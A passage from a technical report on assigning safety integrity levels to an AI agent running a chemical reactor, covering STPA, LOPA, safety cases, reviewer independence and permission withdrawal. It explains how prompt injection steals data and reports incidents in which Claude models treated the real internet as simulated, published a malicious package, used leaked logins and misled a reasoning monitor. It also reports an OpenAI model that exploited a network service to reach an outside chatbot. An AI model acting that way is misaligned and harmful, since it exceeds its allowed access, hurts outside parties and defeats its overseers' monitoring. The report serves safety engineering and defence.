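The plant agent's four functions form six pairs, which a team could review in a morning. The numbers grow quickly for larger agents.

| Functions | Pairs | Combinations of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 11 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,013 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,555 |
| 40 | 780 | About 1.1 trillion |

A team that spent half an hour on each pair of 20 functions would finish in 95 hours. If it spent one minute on each of the million or so combinations, it would need nearly nine years of full-time work. That count excludes the order of the actions and the state of the plant. Three actions can happen in six orders, and a batch has at least four phases. Order matters because the control system in the example rejects a higher set-point if the agent has already suspended the alarm, but doesn't prevent the agent from raising the set-point first and then suspending the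 alarm.

Checking pairs would have worked fairly well for the reactor. The two pairs that include a set-point change give SIL 2 and SIL 3. Losing the alarm makes the trip's target 10 times stricter and losing the relief valve makes it 100 times stricter, so an analyst could multiply the two factors to find that losing both makes it 1,000 times stricter. This shortcut fails when three functions cause harm together but no two of them do.

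With STPA, analysts avoid most of the search by starting from a few hazards and identifying which commands could contribute to each. The team can also shorten the search by listing every fact that more than one function relies on, such as which recipe is running or whether a sensor is accurate, and working out what all the functions would do if the agent had that fact wrong. An agent with 20 functions might have a dozen such facts. This approach misses unrelated mistakes that happen to coincide, but those should be much rarer than mistakes with a shared cause.

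### Rules that restrict combinations

In computer security, some people have proposed simple rules that forbid whole classes of combination, so that nobody has to find the dangerous ones individually. The best known comes from the software developer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection". Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent all three of these:

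- access to private data
- exposure to content that an attacker could have written
- a way to send information out

Language models can't reliably tell their user's instructions from instructions in the text they are reading. An agent that can access private data, read text from outsiders and send messages out can therefore read an attacker's message, follow it, and send the attacker the data. This kind of theft requires all three abilities, so a review that only checks pairs of functions would miss it.

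Willison blames the problem partly on users who combine tools from different suppliers, since no supplier can protect against a combination it doesn't know about. A single tool can also create the problem if it has all three abilities. One tool for the code-hosting site GitHub could read messages from strangers, read private code and publish changes.

The plant agent already has two of them, because it can read secret recipes and maintenance notes that contractors typed. If the maintenance system emails orders to an outside repair company, the agent also has the third, though less obviously, because it can send text out of the plant by filing an order.

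Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea beyond theft. Unless someone supervises it, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three, a person must approve the agent's actions, or there must be another reliable check. The format comes partly from a 2019 guideline for the Chrome browser. Willison's *Chromium Docs* (2025) quotes the guideline, which lets programmers choose at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

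Meta's rule fits the plant well at first. The agent has all three properties, so it shouldn't act alone. The owner could split its work into one session that reads contractors' notes and plant data but changes nothing (A and B), and another that changes set-points but reads only sensor data and the plant's own approved records (B and C). The second session must not treat notes from the first session as trustworthy, or the contractors' text will reach it indirectly.

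The case for such rules is that defences inside the model are weak. Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (2025) describes how researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar attacks. The researchers got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original papers for most of them had reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

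Willison likes Meta's rule but found a flaw in its original diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe". An agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do damage without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg of Meta replied that property B covers every sensitive system, so an agent without B can only change things that don't matter, such as files in an isolated test environment. Meta nevertheless changed the label to "lower risk". The reply resolves Willison's objection, but the rule then protects people only if they correctly identify which systems are sensitive. An owner could easily class the maintenance records as ordinary office data.

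Both rules are about attackers, which leaves a more serious gap for the plant. An employee wrote the old cleaning order in good faith, in the plant's own system. A session that read only trusted records would comply with the Rule of Two and could still suspend the alarm, have the relief valve isolated and set the temperature to 95 °C. Meta lists agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the things its rule doesn't cover.

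Human approval is also a weak fallback for catching hazardous combinations of functions, as the experiment by Hossain and colleagues showed. A request to suspend an alarm looks harmless to the approver unless the screen also shows that the relief valve is out of service.

The owner can write a better rule from the plant's own layer of protection analyses (LOPAs). Anything that can cause the initiating event in a LOPA may not weaken a protection layer in the same LOPA. An agent that writes set-points could then not suspend the high-temperature alarm or order work on the relief valve. The number of rules grows with the number of LOPAs, so it is manageable, and conventional software can enforce them. Giving the two jobs to separate sessions of the same model isn't enough if both read the same maintenance records. The rule also doesn't cover hazards that nobody has analyzed.

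### Models that took the real internet for a simulation

The four incidents in Anthropic's misconfigured security tests show how one belief can affect many kinds of action. In each, Anthropic had asked a Claude model to break into a fictional organisation's computer and find a hidden piece of text, and the instructions described the task as a simulation.

Anthropic considers the Claude Mythos 5 case the worst. The model reached the real internet early in a run of nearly 1,900 actions and kept describing it as simulated. It registered an email account, looked for a phone number, briefly tried to get money, and published a malicious package in the public library that most Python programmers use to install software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. All of them probably belonged to security companies that scan new software. The model then used login details leaked by one of those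 systems to enter a real company's database.

A function-by-function review might have rated "registers an email account" as harmless, but publishing the package required that account. If the internet had been simulated, as the model wrote, none of the steps would have hurt anyone outside the test.

The assessment also directly tests the assumption that a part behaves the same alone as in the whole. Anthropic took the results that Mythos 5 had received from its tools during the run and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly identified only 1% that way in its reasoning during the run. Testing only whether the model could recognise a real system from a single result would have given fairly satisfactory results and missed this difference.

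The model's recent actions seem to have influenced what it did next. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were allowed. When the reminder was the last thing the model read, it stopped 90% of the time, but after three further turns, only 40% of the time. This suggests testing the plant agent on long runs in which it has already acted on a mistake, as well as on separate requests.

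The belief also made one of Anthropic's safeguards less effective. In a later test, the company gave the record of the run to a monitoring model that reads an agent's reasoning and looks for sabotage or unusual recklessness. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the reasoning was removed, it flagged about 50%. A LOPA that treated the agent and this monitor as independent would have been badly wrong. This is good evidence for hiding an agent's reasoning from whatever checks its actions, but in one of the other incidents, the monitor flagged the harm only because the model had described it in its reasoning.

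Mythos 5 may not have been simply mistaken. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the first report from July, attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures, since the models appeared to believe that their targets were simulated. The September assessment withdrew that explanation and described biased reasoning and recklessness. When Anthropic added stronger signs that the internet was real, the model mentioned that possibility much more often but carried on at about the same rate. It gave up its original route only when a message explicitly said that the system was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of the reruns.

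The distinction affects what the owner should fix. Better maintenance records would correct an honest false belief, but they would help much less with an agent that prefers whatever belief lets it finish the job. The limits on combinations therefore have to hold even when the agent has the right information.

In a simulated version of the exercise, Claude Opus 5 took a severely harmful action in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%, compared with 82% for the older Mythos 5. The two newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true, so Anthropic doesn't know how far the result applies to real systems.

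The list of shared beliefs should include "This is only a test", which could affect every reactor on the site at once. Anthropic suggests that models may lean towards this belief because so much of their training takes place in simulations. The plant's owner should keep that in mind after running an agent through thousands of simulated batches.

### Several agents at one plant

A plant may eventually have several agents from different suppliers. Five agents with four functions each would give the plant 20 functions, and perhaps no one company would have the whole list.

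Leveson and Thomas describe a similar problem with much simpler machines. A car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Parked cars on the local ferries moved with their engines off, so the device disabled them, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. The device and the ferries both worked as intended, and only someone who knew about both could have foreseen the problem.

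When two controllers act on the same process without communicating, Leveson and Thomas expect problems from unclear responsibility and from each controller's assumptions about the other's actions. Suppose a pump supplier's agent schedules repairs and the plant's agent runs the batches. The supplier's agent finds a gap in the production schedule and takes the cooling pump out of service, but the plant's agent has just moved a delayed batch into that gap, assuming the pump is available. Each agent decided reasonably given its information, so testing them separately wouldn't have shown a fault.

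There is little experimental evidence about groups of agents. The studies that Baek and colleagues examined mostly involved single agents and covered complex groups and system-wide harm less, though relevant work may exist outside their sample. All of Anthropic's incidents involved a single copy of a model with no attempt to coordinate, and the company is only now adding multi-agent situations to its safety audits.

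One of Anthropic's simulations comes close to testing a group of agents. In it, a model with an impossible task could find a message board where other agents had left notes on how to attack an outside company. None of the eight production models tested carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat on tasks did so in 38% of runs. The notes were part of the test setup and only one agent was active, so the simulation doesn't show how several active agents would affect one another.

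The owner can put every agent, including any that a supplier operates, on the same control structure diagram without waiting for better experiments. If one agent writes a record that another reads, such as a production schedule, the diagram should show that record as a command, because the second agent may act on it as if it were one.

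## Reviewing an allocation and keeping it valid

After the owner's team finishes the analysis, someone has to sign it. The signer may be a plant manager, an outside assessor or a regulator, and usually did none of the analysis. They can accept the allocation, reject it, or accept it for some of the agent's functions and send back the rest.

### What the safety case contains

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) adopts a common definition that ties a safety case to one use in one setting. A safety case for the plant agent on reactor 1 therefore doesn't cover reactor 5 if reactor 5 makes a different product.

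For the burst vessel, the case might look like this.

| Part of the case | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole agent | With the 12 approved recipes, the agent's set-points burst a vessel less than once in 100,000 years | Everything below |
| Answers questions | No operator needs the agent's answers to keep the reactor safe | A separate display, and drills with the agent switched off |
| Files maintenance orders | Nothing goes out of service until a person has checked at the equipment | Tests of the maintenance system, and records of the checks |
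| Changes set-points | At most 0.2 dangerous set-points a year reach the reactor | The safety assessment of the device that rejects set-points above 70 °C |
| Suspends alarms | The agent can't silence the high-temperature alarm on a running reactor | Tests of the alarm system with feed in the vessel |
| Independence | No single fault defeats both the device and the trip | A dependent failure analysis |
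| Interactions | No sequence of permitted actions weakens a layer that the calculation counts | An STPA, and tests of the limits that came out of it |

Other hazards, such as the build-up of unreacted feed, need their own top claims.

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* explains that a checklist taken from a standard lets an auditor confirm that every required document exists, but leaves implicit why those documents together show that the system is safe. That is tolerable while the assumptions behind the standard hold, for example that safety functions are fairly simple. Those assumptions don't hold for an agent, so the owner has to write the reasoning down.

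The owner also has to write down the assumptions. The same paper gives the example of an infrared camera that can detect workers only if their body heat shows through their clothes. No other component can guarantee that, so the site may have to restrict what people wear. The plant's case assumes 12 recipes, so nobody may let the agent run a thirteenth.

In Hawkins and colleagues' pattern, the top claim is only that the learned component meets the safety requirements allocated to it. The pattern assumes that those requirements are correct, which has to be proved in the safety case for the whole system. A reviewer who receives only the component's safety case should also ask for the system's.

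### Questions for the reviewer

The questions below start with those that are quick to check and can end the review early.

| | Question | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which agent, site and use does the case cover? | No model version or list of tools, or a use as vague as "plant support" |
| 2 | Does every level belong to a function? | A phrase like "our SIL 2 model" |
| 3 | Does the list of functions match what the agent's accounts can do? | The reviewer logs in as the agent and finds an action that isn't on the list |
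| 4 | Where does each required level come from? | A level with no frequency behind it, or the whole tolerable frequency spent on each of several causes |
| 5 | Does each protection layer count only once? | One operator gets credit for approving set-points and for answering the alarm |
| 6 | Does the evidence measure failures in this use? | A benchmark score in place of a PFD |
| 7 | Why would the two parts of a divided requirement fail separately? | No dependent failure analysis, or one that stops at "different suppliers" |
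| 8 | What happens if the agent believes something false about the plant? | Each function's analysis assumes that the other functions work |
| 9 | What enforces each limit? | An instruction in the agent's prompt |
| 10 | What would make the owner take a permission back? | No figure, no deadline and nobody's name |

Question 6 also covers a subtler substitution. For a language model, an argument about a process ("the developers complied with this standard") can't replace an argument about a product ("the system is free of this hazard"), a distinction Gleirscher and Kugele make.

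To see how much questions 5 and 7 can change, suppose the owner submits a case for removing the trip. It starts from 0.2 dangerous set-points a year. The owner claims a tenfold reduction each for an approver, a second language model that checks set-points, and the operator who answers the alarm, and a hundredfold reduction for the relief valve:

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.000002 bursts a year

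That is a fifth of the tolerable rate of 0.00001 bursts a year. At question 5, the reviewer learns that the approver and the operator are the same person at night, and strikes out one factor of ten. At question 7, the reviewer finds no dependent failure analysis for the checking model and strikes out another. The result is 0.0002 bursts a year, which is 20 times the tolerable rate and the same figure that made the trip necessary.

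The reviewer doesn't have to prove that the layers fail together, because the burden is on the owner to show that they don't.

If the argument for one function fails, the reviewer can still accept the other three. The reviewer should normally return the whole case if the argument about independence or interactions fails, because the arguments for single functions rely on it.

### Who may review

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 has three degrees of independence for the people who assess functional safety: an independent person, an independent department and an independent organisation. The minimum degree required rises with the safety integrity level.

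| Level | Who may assess the work, at a minimum |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | An independent person |
| SIL 2 | An independent person or department |
| SIL 3 | An independent department or organisation |
| SIL 4 | An independent organisation |

Where the table gives two options, the stricter one is more appropriate if the team has little experience with similar designs, the design is complex, or the technology is new. All three conditions apply to an AI agent. For earlier work such as the hazard analysis, the minimum level of independence depends on the consequences instead, and a hazard that could kill one person calls for an independent person or department. So although the reactor's trip only needs SIL 1, somebody from another department should assess the hazard analysis behind it.

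The third edition, which is close to publication, adds an annex of requirements on independence and more detailed requirements on competence. IEC describes the annex as covering "functional safety assurance activities", which sounds broader than assessment alone. The competence requirements will be hard to meet when reviewing an agent, because few people understand all three of reactors, functional safety and language models. The reviewer will probably have to be a small team. A language model could help the team check that the tables are consistent, but it shouldn't count as an independent reviewer, since it may share the agent's blind spots.

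AI developers are starting to set up similar reviews. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. In November the company described three stages for a model: research, use by its own staff, and release. A model must pass a safety review of both itself and its safeguards before moving to the next stage, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a report on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

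An internal safety advisory group may review these decisions. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group consists of company leaders. OpenAI's leadership can reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Such a group is an independent department at best on IEC's scale of independence, which seems low for such new technology. A reviewer also needs the authority to stop a project, which an advisory group lacks.

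OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four outside organisations that will assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The protocols include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. Both seem necessary, since Apollo has published research jointly with OpenAI.

### What regular testing does for a valve

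The reviewer accepts the agent and the plant as they are on a particular day. Keeping the case valid for the hardware mostly requires regular testing.

The trip's feed valve sits open for months and could seize without anyone noticing. Suppose dangerous faults occur in the trip at a rate of λ per hour, and a technician tests it every T hours and immediately repairs whatever is wrong. A fault will on average occur halfway between two tests and stay hidden for T/2 hours. The share of the time that the trip is out of action, which is also its probability of failure on demand (PFD), is therefore about

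PFD = λT/2

With λ = 10⁻⁵ per hour, a yearly test (T = 8,760 hours) gives a PFD of 0.044 and a monthly test (T = 730 hours) gives 0.004. The trip's target is 0.05, so a yearly test is just enough. If the technician tests two months late each time, the PFD rises to 0.051 and the trip misses its target, though it stays within SIL 1.

The formula assumes that the test finds every fault. Suppose instead that a monthly test finds nine faults in ten, and the rest stay hidden until somebody replaces the trip after ten years (87,600 hours). The PFD is then

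0.9 × 10⁻⁵ × 730/2 + 0.1 × 10⁻⁵ × 87,600/2 = 0.003 + 0.044 = 0.047

The faults that the test can't find undo almost all the benefit of testing monthly rather than yearly.

### Why it does less for a learned model

A learned model's faults are like those the valve test misses, except that they are present from the first day. For example, the agent's model might misjudge one kind of recipe that comes up in one request out of 100 and isn't included in the test.

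| Time between tests | PFD of the trip | Share of requests the model gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.044 | 0.01 |
| One month | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| One day | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

Testing the trip more often shortens the time that a fault stays hidden, but testing the model more often has no such benefit because the model doesn't wear out between tests.

A technician can replace a seized valve with another of the same design, and the old evidence about that design still applies. But to repair a model, the supplier has to retrain it or somebody has to change its instructions, and either change produces a different system.

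Regular tests of an agent are still useful because they can reveal changes. If the owner sends it the same 200 set-point requests every night, a sudden shift in the answers would suggest that the supplier has replaced the model. Testing new cases each month also adds evidence about the failure rate, but doesn't lower it.

### Changes that reopen the analysis

IEC 61508 requires an impact analysis before anyone modifies a safety-related system. If the change affects safety, the work goes back to whichever earlier stage the change affects. An engineer who changes one line of an ordinary program can trace which functions use that line, but nobody can trace which functions depend on a particular weight in a model or a sentence in the prompt included with every request.

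| Change | What it can invalidate | Where the work restarts |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Test results for every function | Testing |
| Edited prompt | Test results for every function that uses the prompt | Testing |
| New tool | The list of functions and the study of interactions | The hazard table |
| Wider permissions | Protection layers that the agent can now reach | Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) |
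| New recipe | The limits on the device and the trip | The hazard table |
| Fewer people on a shift | Credit for the operator and the approver | LOPA |

A new tool can create more work than expected. If it gives the plant agent a fifth function, the number of combinations of two or more functions rises from 11 to 26.

The last two changes in the table don't involve the agent, so the people who maintain it may never hear about them. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of models that predict which COVID-19 patients in intensive care will die. These models are very sensitive to admission criteria, which vary with demand and capacity. A hospital that fills up may start admitting only sicker patients, and the model's old accuracy figures would no longer apply.

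OpenAI, for example, reviews a model again when its permissions expand. When a model leaves the research stage, staff can use it with access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Even if the model is identical to the one in the sandbox, OpenAI first tests it again, partly by replaying records of earlier coding work. Before public release, the company also goes back through the monitoring alerts from internal use, according to 日本時事新聞.

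If the safety case relies on the model's own record, each edit to the prompt means repeating 109,000 simulated set-point decisions. That could discourage improvements: the owner may put up with a bad prompt, or an engineer may quietly edit it without repeating the tests. In the case laid out above, the set-point claim relies instead on the device that rejects anything above 70 °C. A new model then needs a much smaller check, mainly that it can't get around the limits and doesn't send the device so many bad set-points that operators stop looking into them.

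If the owner relies on the model's record, the contract should let them stay on the old version while they test the new one. If the supplier won't agree, the function should go back to "asks first" on the day of the update.

### What to record in use

The figures in the safety case are predictions, and daily operation tests them. The LOPA is based on the assumptions that 0.2 dangerous set-points a year reach the reactor and that the operator misses one alarm in ten. The trip should then have to respond to one of the agent's mistakes 0.02 times a year, or once in 50 years. If it has to respond to one in the first year, the assumptions are probably wrong, because there would be only a 2% chance of that if they were right.

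Near misses happen more often than events this rare, so the owner can learn sooner by counting them. At the plant, the best ones to count are the set-points that the device rejects. If the device usually rejects three a month but rejects 12 in the month after an update, the owner knows that something has changed, because chance alone would produce 12 or more in only about one month out of 14,000. The owner may find this out long before a dangerous set-point reaches the reactor.

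Overrides are harder to interpret. If the approver rejected 5% of the agent's requests in March and 1% in September, the agent may have improved or the approver may have stopped reading. Planting a few obviously dangerous requests can show whether the approver is still reading. A year without alarms also doesn't show whether operators would respond to one, so the owner has to test that assumption with drills.

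### Waymo's freeway permit

An authority can withdraw autonomy from one function, as happened when Waymo's cars were banned from California freeways. Waymo runs driverless robotaxis in 15 American metropolitan areas. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that on 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer had to swerve in front of it.

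On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the cars from driving themselves on freeways. According to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, the DMV cited "recurring incursions" by Waymo's vehicles "into active construction zones", which had continued despite corrective actions. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction covers the permits for both carrying passengers and driverless testing.

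Waymo's driverless rides on city streets continued, and it can still test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. In effect, the DMV reduced freeway driving to a supervised level of autonomy and didn't change city driving.

Waymo's overall record did not prevent this. The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers across its driverless miles, but an average over all driving can hide a fault in one part of it. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions in the closure, so the DMV also acted on near misses. A rule based on collisions would have missed the problem. Under the draft regulations in California DMV (2025), for example, officials would judge some less automated features by their test miles and by collisions that caused more than $1,000 of damage.

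The testing that California requires before it grants a permit cannot replace this kind of follow-up. Under rules approved in April, makers of light vehicles must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). If a car drove 50,000 miles without a failure, that would show with 95% confidence only that it fails less than once in about 17,000 miles.

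It is harder to tell whether the DMV drew the boundary in the right place. Cities have roadworks too, and a car that doesn't recognise a closure on a freeway may not recognise one in a side street. Lower speeds make the mistake less dangerous, which is a good reason to treat city driving separately, but somebody should still check whether the fault occurs there. Waymo drew a wider boundary than the state could by also pausing freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

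This was Waymo's second pause of the year. It had stopped its freeway rides in May, and in June it told federal regulators that its cars had entered closed freeway work zones more than a dozen times. It resumed the rides later in the year, and the problem came back. The DMV now wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

### Conditions for withdrawing a permission

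The plant's owner should write the conditions for withdrawal before the agent starts work, because people who depend on the agent may be tempted to explain away the first bad event. Suppose the agent changes set-points on its own, and the owner is choosing between two rules.

| The agent loses the permission after | Chance in a year if it is as good as assumed (0.2 dangerous set-points a year) | Chance in a year if it is ten times worse (2 a year) |
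|---|---|---|
| The first dangerous set-point | 18% | 86% |
| The second within a year | 2% | 59% |

The first rule is better here. It will sometimes penalise a good agent, but then someone only has to approve set-points by hand for a few weeks, while the second rule leaves a bad agent in place in four years out of ten.

The owner also has to decide how much autonomy to withdraw. If the cause lies in one tool, such as a wrong unit in the set-point interface, only that function is affected. If the agent misread the maintenance records, every function that relies on them should go back to "asks first" until somebody finds out why.

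Withdrawing an agent's permission is usually too slow to count as a protection layer. In September 2026, an OpenAI research model exploited a misconfigured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, a person began investigating three minutes later, and the company stopped the job about two and a half hours after that. A reaction can run away in less time than the detection took. Withdrawing the permission prevents the next dangerous set-point, but the device and the trip have to deal with the first.

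Any operator should be able to withdraw a permission immediately, without asking a manager. Operators must then set temperatures by hand, so they need to do this often enough to stay in practice, or they will do it worse than the agent. Restoring the permission should require the reviewer's agreement and evidence about the particular failure. If the agent misjudged an unusual recipe, for instance, another month of ordinary batches proves very little. About 1,100 failure-free tests on unusual recipes would be relevant evidence, and they should start after the repair, because the repair changes the agent.
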